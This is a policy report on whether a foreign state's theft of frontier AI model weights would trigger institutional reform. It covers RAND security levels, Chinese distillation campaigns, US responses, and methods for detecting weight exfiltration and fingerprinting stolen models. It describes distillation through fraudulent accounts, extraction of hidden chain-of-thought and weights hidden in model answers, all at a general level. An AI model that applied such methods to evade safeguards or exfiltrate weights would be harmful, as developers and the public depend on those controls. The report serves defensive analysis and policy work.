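# Theft of frontier AI model weights by a foreign state as a security shock

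## Model weights, state theft and what a security shock is

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips and software can run the model. That makes the weights of a frontier model (one at least as capable as the best of its time) an obvious target for spies, and former American officials say they have warned about the danger for years. The effect of such a theft on the victim country is less clear. Its discovery might push the government to rebuild its security institutions within months, or it might lead only to an indictment and a week of bad press. Most of the evidence concerns the United States as victim and China as suspect.

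### What a thief gets

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers and combines them, through many layers, with the model's own numbers, called weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token, which is about three-quarters of a word. The weights start out random, and training on an enormous amount of text adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. When training stops, the developer saves the weights to files.

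Nearly all the expense of producing a model's weights comes from training, the process of finding the right numbers. RAND (2024), a research institute with long ties to US national security, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Today's models probably cost much more. The finished weights are cheap to store. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour.

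The size of the weights helps the defender, because two terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than an email. One defense is hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to get out. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about this idea. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would fail against attackers and badly hamper legitimate use.

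RAND lists two requirements for running a stolen model. One is computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which an engineer can memorize and an outsider might work out from the structure of the weights. In practice, a thief would also need enough chips to hold the model. Two terabytes of weights would take 25 of Nvidia's H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to store. Somebody would also have to write or obtain the serving software that splits the model across those chips, and fix it when it breaks. None of this would delay a state with its own AI industry for long, and Chinese companies already serve large models of their own. But chips would limit the scale of use, so a government could probably use a stolen model for its own analysts or hackers well before any company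 could offer it to the public.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that the thief could also run the models without the developer's oversight and without some of its safety mechanisms. Access through the developer's own service is much less valuable because the developer can cut it off, which it cannot do with copied weights. In a 2026 incident at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the path stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights.

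RAND counts one earlier case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. There is no sign that a state was behind either. A stolen copy comes without the training data, research code or staff, and it becomes outdated as the developer trains better models.

### RAND's five security levels

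RAND's study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its researchers listed 38 routes by which an attacker might get at weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and armed break-ins. The list also includes distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Distillation copies some of a model's behavior but not its weights, so it is not weight theft in the strict sense, which means copying the files themselves by intrusion, through an insider or by physical access. The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined one security level for each class.

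| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Some of what it demands of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
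| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The line between SL4 and SL5 matters most for state theft, and it depends on the attacker's priorities as much as on its skill. An SL4 system should withstand operations that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant for the few operations that such a state cares about most. If Beijing gave stealing a frontier model that priority, SL4 would not be enough. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community, which would bring the government into the labs even without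 a theft.

All this rests on expert judgment, which was least reliable for the highest security levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Where the leading labs stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3), according to the fullest account of the report, Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that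 they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair about precision, since an outsider may miss controls that a company keeps private, but Anthropic conceded much the same overall in its own August risk report, as Faisal summarizes it. The company judged its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Its safeguards at the time were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic thought that none of its rivals had adequate security either.

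The rating still calls for some caution because Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also notes that the rating applies to the labs and not to particular models, so a company might protect its best unreleased model better or worse than the rating suggests. Other evidence is consistent with the report, however. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, and notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covered a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Neither episode amounts to weight theft, which takes much more than getting into a company's systems, but if a few researchers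 can get in, an intelligence service presumably can too.

Competition gives the labs a reason not to move up the scale. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that better security would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Each of these measures could slow model development, and a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concludes that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

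Two days before the report came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some of the encryption in use today. Faisal notes that an adversary that obtained the same discoveries, by theft or its own research, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. According to ynet, American authorities stressed that the threat was neither immediate nor broad.

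As of early December 2026, no state theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The closest official accusation concerns distillation. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on such extraction.

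The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record does support the view that a capable state could probably take the weights if it made them a priority.

### Shock and reorganization

A security shock is a sudden public event after which a government creates, merges or redirects security institutions within a couple of years. The standard American example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. Less than fifteen months later, Congress had voted to merge all or part of 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security.

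Because the definition includes the outcome, a theft cannot be classed as a shock on the day it makes the news. An event can be expensive and humiliating and still not qualify. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists unauthorized exfiltration of a model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". This shows that at least one likely victim takes the prospect seriously, but not whether the US government would reorganize in response.

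A reorganization is a change in which body exists, who commands it or what it may lawfully do. New money, guidance and prosecutions do not count. The test is deliberately strict because governments nearly always do something after an embarrassment, and a looser test would make every spy case a shock. The September advisory on distillation is guidance, so it does not count. The House report offers recommendations, which would count only if Congress or the president acted on them by making one of these changes.

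Some proposals for protecting the labs would be reorganizations and others would not. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A law that let an agency inspect labs and impose security standards on them would be a reorganization, because it would change what a government body may do. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. If existing agencies provided these under their current powers, that would not be a reorganization, however useful the help.

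A current case shows why the cause of a reorganization needs as much care as the result. In mid-September 2026, President Trump announced a new agency called AI Force, which *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes as a response to industry leaders' statements about the need to slow AI development. If the announcement leads to a working agency, that will be a reorganization, but one that began with an argument about the pace of AI rather than a theft. It would also make any later test harder to interpret. If a weight theft came to light in 2027 and the agency then grew, some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

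### The argument in five premises

The claim that a state's theft of model weights would act as a security shock assumes the theft has already happened. It depends on five further conditions, which this report tests one at a time below.

1. **Discovery.** Someone detects the theft, and the fact becomes public.
2. **Attribution.** Investigators trace the theft to a foreign state, to a standard of proof that the government and its critics will accept.
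3. **Loss.** Someone can show what the theft cost, for instance in money, in safety or in the lead that the victim held over its rivals.
4. **Alarm.** The public, or at least the political elite, finds the loss frightening and not merely regrettable.
5. **Institutional change.** The alarm produces a reorganization, and not just a larger budget, new guidance or a trial.

All five premises are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone, so someone who finds each one plausible can still be overconfident about the whole argument. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 60 percent each, the figure drops to roughly one in thirteen. These percentages are only illustrative, and the real ones surely differ from premise to premise.

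Some of the links can also be skipped. People can become alarmed before anyone proves a loss, and politicians can blame China before investigators have finished their work. A government could even learn of a theft through secret channels and change its institutions without saying why. Congress already receives material on the subject that voters do not see, because the House committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex. A secret response might produce a real reorganization, but it would not be a security shock, which requires a public event. Premise 5 cannot be skipped, because the claim is false if nothing changes in which bodies exist, who runs them or what they may do, however loud the outcry.

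## How weight theft differs from copying a model through its answers

People in Washington use "AI theft" for at least three different acts: copying a model's weights, taking the documents and code that explain how to build such a model, and distillation, in which a company pays for ordinary access to a model and trains a rival on its answers. Distillation dominated the debate in 2026, and the US government has publicly accused Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale. The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of the shock argument, but only a partial one, because the accusations do not include taking weights.

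### Weights, documents and answers

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, argues that frontier companies should protect weights first, because a thief gets the finished model and can modify it or build on it. Helen Toner is a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Stolen documents and code are worth less than weights at first, because the thief still needs chips, data and staff to use them. They contain what Toner calls algorithmic secrets, private knowledge of how to design and train models. These secrets may stay useful longer than weights, since a good training method also helps with the next model. They are also easier to take, because one can fit in a sentence and researchers remember many of them when they change employers. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in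 2023 took material of this kind. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips.

| | What the thief gets | What the thief can do with it | US law | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files of several terabytes | Run the whole model, alter it, build on it | Trade-secret theft, or economic espionage if the thief means or knows it will benefit a foreign government | Unusual access to storage, a very large outgoing transfer |
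| Documents or code | Designs, training methods, software | Improve its own models, given chips, data and staff | The same trade-secret laws | Downloads and file access, or nothing if an employee simply remembers |
| Answers (distillation) | Millions of responses from the model | Train another model to imitate some of its skills | Breach of contract, possibly fraud or unauthorized computer access | Every question and answer, usually under a false name |

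Copying weights or secret documents is plainly a crime, but current law is less clear on distillation, even though officials call it "theft". Training on another model's output is not illegal in itself, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes, and Toner describes the Chinese campaigns as a contractual violation. Export controls did not cover the campaigns as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Fake accounts make the legal case stronger. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and to unauthorized access under the main US hacking law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* also suggests that the hacking law may fit better than trade-secret law, because the companies deliberately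 used false credentials to get around access restrictions. Prosecutors would struggle to enforce any indictment against people in China.

The two also leave different evidence. A company that distills a model has to get every answer from the victim's hosted model, so an American company has a record of what it took, though it is hard to identify who was asking. The developer may not have that record. If the questions come through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon sees them but Anthropic may not, because Amazon promises customers that it will not share their inputs with the model's maker. A weight thief needs the victim's systems only once, so the developer has no record of how the stolen model is used afterward.

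### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. A developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. Google makes its lighter Gemini Flash models this way, and academics use the technique too. It becomes a problem when a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service.

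The leading American labs restrict access from China, so a Chinese company must get around those restrictions before it can copy a model through its answers. It can use "transfer stations", resellers that supply accounts and forward requests through rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS found one reseller of Claude access with more than 50,000 transactions, and an operator that lists a "ban cost" among its business expenses. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

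The company then sends questions to the stronger model. If it wants its own model to get better at repairing software, it might prepare a hundred thousand repair tasks, send them to Claude or GPT, save the answers and discard the repairs that fail automated tests. It would also like the chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model produces on the way to an answer, because the student model can learn from it how to reach the answer. Many American labs hide this working, but some prompts can still extract it. The stronger model can also be used to clean errors out of existing training data or grade the student's attempts. DeepSeek used Claude largely as a grader, according to Just Security.

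Finally, the company trains its own model on what it has collected. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate the saved solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself and gets a reward when the grader marks an attempt correct. A better student can then take on harder problems, so each round makes the next more productive.

The result is a new model with its own weights. It picks up skills that the questions covered but may not pick up others. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum quoted by Asia Times that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The company still needs a capable base model, chips and engineers. Distillation also cannot copy a model that the developer keeps for internal use, because outsiders cannot send it questions, but a thief could still steal that model's weights. Toner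 concludes that distillation can speed up or skip some phases of development but cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

Two other features make distillation more worrying. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep substantial abilities from the original but have weaker safety limits on their use. Other Chinese developers can also benefit by distilling from the first company's model, without the account problems that company faced.

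### The campaigns of 2026

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data out of OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", some using new and disguised methods, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, Google described similar attempts on Gemini, including one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, but did not name the companies behind them. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

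That is nearly 700 exchanges per account. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of that would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model. This overstates the difference, since a third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. The exchanges were also split unevenly, with MiniMax alone accounting for over 13 million. They still amounted to a lot of data, and the labs could count only the campaigns they had detected.

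Later campaigns were bigger. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). By September, the number of training queries linked to Alibaba had reached 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

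If Anthropic's account is right, public warnings were not enough to stop the Alibaba campaign, which ran from April 22 to June 5. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a bill to punish distillation. The White House published its own accusation on April 23, and the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message on April 24.

### What the government did

The White House made its accusation in a memorandum from Kratsios, National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, principally in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, but he named no companies. The memorandum committed the administration to sharing information with the labs, helping them coordinate, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The press used stronger language,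 as in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Next Web noted that President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping three weeks after the memorandum. That may be one reason the commitments were so mild.

The bill before the House committee was H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republicans had introduced a week earlier. The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the government 180 days to identify which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and whether any foreign government agency had helped them. The government would then publish a list of the attackers. The Commerce Department would have to consider adding them to the Entity List, its export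 blacklist, and the president would gain explicit authority to freeze their property. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* stresses that the president would not be required to use that authority.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, does not separate weight theft from copying a model through its answers. It lists model weights among the "capabilities" that foreign companies acquire through extraction attacks, but its definition of such an attack depends on how the attacker queries the model. Read literally, the bill might not cover someone who broke in and copied the weights.

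Alarm rose again in July, when Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3. A senior White House official accused the company of building it by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated that charge and named five other companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They advised American labs to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

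Sanctions have not followed. As of mid-October, the Commerce Department had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and Commerce to use the list. There is no sign that either had done so by early December. Commerce did list Z.AI, under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025, but for helping to modernize China's military. The listing does not seem to have stopped Z.AI from distilling, since the NSA, CISA and FBI found that it had taken billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

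Congress has mostly discussed guidance and information sharing. In October, members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defense (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Some senators had already sought an antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption would address Toner's complaint that the labs' lawyers hold back cooperation against distillers because they fear antitrust liability.

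The toughest federal measure so far is a rule on AI chips in other companies' data centers abroad. Commerce issued it in November (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and it took effect on November 19. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power overseas. The rule could hurt the distillers badly, but it extends an export control system that Commerce already ran.

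Officials responded to distillation by sharing information, publishing advice and sending a protest, all of which they could already do. None of this amounts to a reorganization, and nobody appears to have created a new agency in response. The labs changed more. In October, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning, and separated older models more strictly from newer ones.

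### How the episode bears on the shock argument

Three of the five premises are worth checking against this record: attribution, loss and alarm.

Attribution to companies has been fairly successful. Three labs reported similar behavior, two of them named Chinese companies, and three federal agencies later published a longer list. But the agencies' case contains an error that critics can easily find. They accuse DeepSeek of distilling several American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, while R1 had been public since January 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this, but the dates as printed cannot be right. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but a similar one would seriously weaken a public case about stolen weights.

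Attribution to the Chinese state is much weaker. The agencies' phrase is "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can be aware of what its companies do without ordering or helping them. CNAS points out that the three campaigns in Anthropic's disclosure used similar methods, and that some transfer stations send traffic over state-linked telecom networks. Both facts are consistent with central coordination, but also with companies using the same resellers in a country where the state is involved in the big carriers. Toner asked the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the companies were coordinating, with or without government help. H.R. 8283 would require a similar inquiry, so its sponsors evidently thought the question was still open.

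The disagreement about loss is deeper. CNAS and Just Security treat distillation as a serious national security problem. In their view, it bypasses all the weight security that labs have paid for. It also undercuts the chip controls, because part of the computation for training Chinese models runs on American computers. The capabilities may then reach the Chinese military. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, described in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found Chinese military researchers using OpenAI and Anthropic outputs to train defense systems. CNAS also argues that well-funded companies in a ruthless market keep distilling models, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile.

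Toner accepts that the campaigns happened and that they help Chinese developers, but it was not clear from public information how much they help. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely behind. Chinese researchers are inventive, and policy that assumes otherwise would be mistaken. Toner also worries that a fixation on distillation could draw money and attention away from worse problems, including the theft of weights.

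CNAS's argument from behavior is weaker than it looks, because distillation is cheap and a company would keep doing it even if the gain were modest. CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the gain directly. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have none of the materials for this, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

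Events since Toner testified offer a rough substitute for that experiment. The American labs' defenses improved during the autumn, and Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If so, distillation was a real help to at least one leading Chinese company. But this is one anonymous source and one late model, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, which suggests that chips matter a great deal too. The evidence supports CNAS somewhat more than it did in April, but it is still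 far from enough to estimate the loss. Weight theft would at least remove the doubt about what the thief had obtained, even if a stolen model is worth less when rivals can already copy part of it through its answers.

People who work on these questions were alarmed. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release of Kimi K3 squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. A 43 to 0 vote is also rare on a contentious issue. But the complaints also met plenty of derision, because the accusers had built their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that the US government's interest in keeping these capabilities away from the Chinese military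 does not depend on the labs' innocence. That seems right, but it is a harder case to make to the public than one about stolen weights.

The episode had named suspects and an alarmed elite, but institutions did not change. This is only moderate evidence against the shock argument. Distillation came to light over two years, with no single moment of discovery, and it copied only part of each model's abilities. The labs could also fight back themselves, so the government had less reason to step in. A theft of weights could be sudden and complete, and no later safeguard would undo it.

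### Whether the word "theft" is wearing out

If a state stole weights in 2027, people would already have heard for a year that China was stealing American AI. There is no direct evidence on how they would react to the theft, so what follows is partly guesswork.

Earlier accusations of copying could weaken the reaction to a weight theft. Most voters do not know what weights are, and "China steals AI model" may look to them like a headline they have already seen. Officials have already used strong words about the lesser act of copying a model through its answers, so they would have to explain why weight theft is different. They would also face skeptics who remember the muddled dates in the September advisory and the labs' own record with copyrighted books.

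Inside the government, the effect is probably the opposite. Officials now have a list of suspects, draft legislation, contacts in the labs and a public position that this behavior threatens national security. The members who voted for H.R. 8283 would find it hard to ignore something worse. After so many warnings, a successful weight theft would also look like negligence, and looking for someone to blame can strongly motivate reform.

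The distillation fight, though, has mostly produced ways to punish China. H.R. 8283 would assign work to the State and Commerce Departments and give the president sanctions powers. It would not let any agency inspect a lab or order it to improve its security. After a theft, an angry Congress would probably turn to this bill first and could pass it within weeks, while American security agencies went on much as before.

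## Whether a theft would be discovered and made public

A theft can cause a shock only if people learn of it. Normally the developer has to notice the theft and tell the government, and then the developer, an official or a leaker has to tell the public. Any of these steps might not happen. The order can also differ, because an intelligence agency might learn of the theft before the developer does.

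### How a developer might notice

A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the developer's model goes on answering customers as before. A spy also has no reason to reveal the theft by demanding a ransom. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a record of an unusual transfer, an informant, an intercepted message, or a model elsewhere that is suspiciously similar to its own.

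Transfer records are the most direct evidence of a theft. A lab that logs who reads its weight files and how much data leaves its network has a fair chance of noticing two terabytes leaving. The servers that run the model for customers are harder to monitor because they hold the weights and constantly send out data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to catch a hijacked server that hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A trusted machine runs the same prompt through the same model and compares the two answers, which should be nearly identical. Small differences between runs are normal, so the researchers estimated how much disagreement an uncompromised server produces and treated anything beyond that as suspicious. They tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, far fewer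 than a trillion.

Any one answer is weak evidence, however. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence across answers in a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1. Mismatches raise it and matches lower it, in steps chosen so that honest traffic does not raise it on average. The chance that honest traffic ever pushes the score above 1,000 is therefore at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring goes on. A lab that gives several million answers a day needs this kind of guarantee, because a detector that misfired once in a million answers would raise several false alarms a day, and staff would soon start ignoring them. The guarantee holds only if the mismatch rate measured on trusted traffic also applies to live traffic.

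Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers, so at least one frontier lab takes the problem seriously, though neither paper is evidence that a lab runs such a system in production. Both methods also cover only one way of taking the weights, and would not detect an employee copying the files from storage.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The best current figures on how long intruders go undetected come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For cyber espionage, the median was 122 days. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor planted on network equipment that ordinary security software does not cover, stayed for nearly 400 days.

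These figures probably understate how long intrusions go undetected, because they exclude those that nobody has found. But they count from first entry, which may come long before the intruder reaches anything valuable, and a frontier lab presumably guards its weights better than an average company guards its email. Still, 122 days is more than five times as long as it would take to copy out two terabytes, even under a cap of one megabyte per second.

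Late discovery also makes it harder to establish what was taken. Kutscher warns that companies which delete their logs after 90 days cannot reconstruct how a long-term intruder got in or how far it went. Such a lab might know that a foreign intelligence service had been inside its network for a year, but not whether it had taken the weights. Executives would have to decide whether to report a theft they could neither confirm nor rule out, and many would be tempted to wait for better evidence that would never come.

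Many victims learn of a breach from someone else. In Mandiant's investigations, the victim found the first evidence 52 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in 2024, so outsiders still notified the victim in nearly half the cases. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also learned of the contractors' unauthorized use of its models in 2026 from an outside tip.

Ordinary companies looked worse at detecting intrusions in another 2026 episode. During security tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. PBS News reported that two of them said they had not detected the activity. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed before Anthropic contacted them, but Anthropic was still trying to reach one, so the PBS count is safer. Three organizations are a tiny sample, and none of them was guarding a frontier model.

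### Recognizing a stolen model

A theft that goes unnoticed when it happens might still be discovered later if someone recognizes the stolen model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) frames the task as deciding whether a suspect model derives from a known one, through further training or compression, or was trained independently. A useful fingerprint must survive such changes to a stolen model and must not appear in unrelated models. Even a 1 percent false-positive rate would, on average, wrongly implicate one developer for every hundred independent models tested.

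The strongest evidence is in the weights themselves. A model's weights form matrices, which are large tables of numbers that each stretch their input by certain amounts in certain directions. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from these amounts, called singular values, and from related quantities called eigenvalues. Reordering a matrix's rows and columns does not change its singular values, so two versions of the same model can match even if their files look different. In the paper's experiments, the fingerprint stayed accurate after the model was fine-tuned, had some weights removed or was stored at lower precision. Zhang and colleagues also say that earlier methods were prone to false positives or open to false claims of ownership, which is a good reason not to accuse another country based on one test.

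*FNF* (2026) compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. Related models show consistent patterns, and the method can recognize a copy even after its dimensions and architecture have changed. A developer could instead plant a mark in its model, but the mark often makes the model worse, and this approach does not help with models already released.

Methods for identifying a stolen model work much better when investigators have the suspect model's files. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that fingerprints based on weights require full access to the suspect model and may be costly for very large models. Fingerprints based on internal activity usually need at least partial access. Investigators who can only send the model questions have to judge it by its answers.

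A model's answers are poor evidence that its weights were stolen, because distillation also makes one model answer like another. If a new Chinese model sounded exactly like Claude, the obvious explanation in 2026 would be that its developer had trained it on Claude's answers. Comparing the two models' weights could show whether there had been a theft, and Chinese companies often publish theirs, but a company that had stolen a model would be foolish to do so. If an intelligence service ran the stolen model on its own computers for its own analysts, investigators would have no model to test. Fingerprinting could therefore catch a careless commercial thief, or confirm a suspicion once an agency had obtained a copy of the suspect model, but it is unlikely to be how the world first learns of a state theft.

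### Whom the company would have to tell

Suppose the developer does notice. Four sets of rules matter most in late 2026, and they differ a great deal in what triggers them.

| Rule | When a weight theft triggers it | Deadline | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | A listed company decides that the incident is material to investors | Four business days after that decision, with a possible national-security delay | The public |
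| California's SB 53 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach, with exfiltration of weights as a listed example | Five days after the company becomes aware | The European Commission's AI Office |

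California's SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights and used them quietly would not trigger that clause. The law's other triggers do not cover this case either. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the definition of such a risk, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is largely about dangerous things that a model does, such as acts that would be murder or theft if a human committed them, rather than about a person stealing the model.

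When the duty does apply, the developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. The public would learn little from this, since the office's annual report contains only anonymized and aggregated information. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that members of the public can also report incidents. Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law kept much of California's approach but dropped the injury condition.

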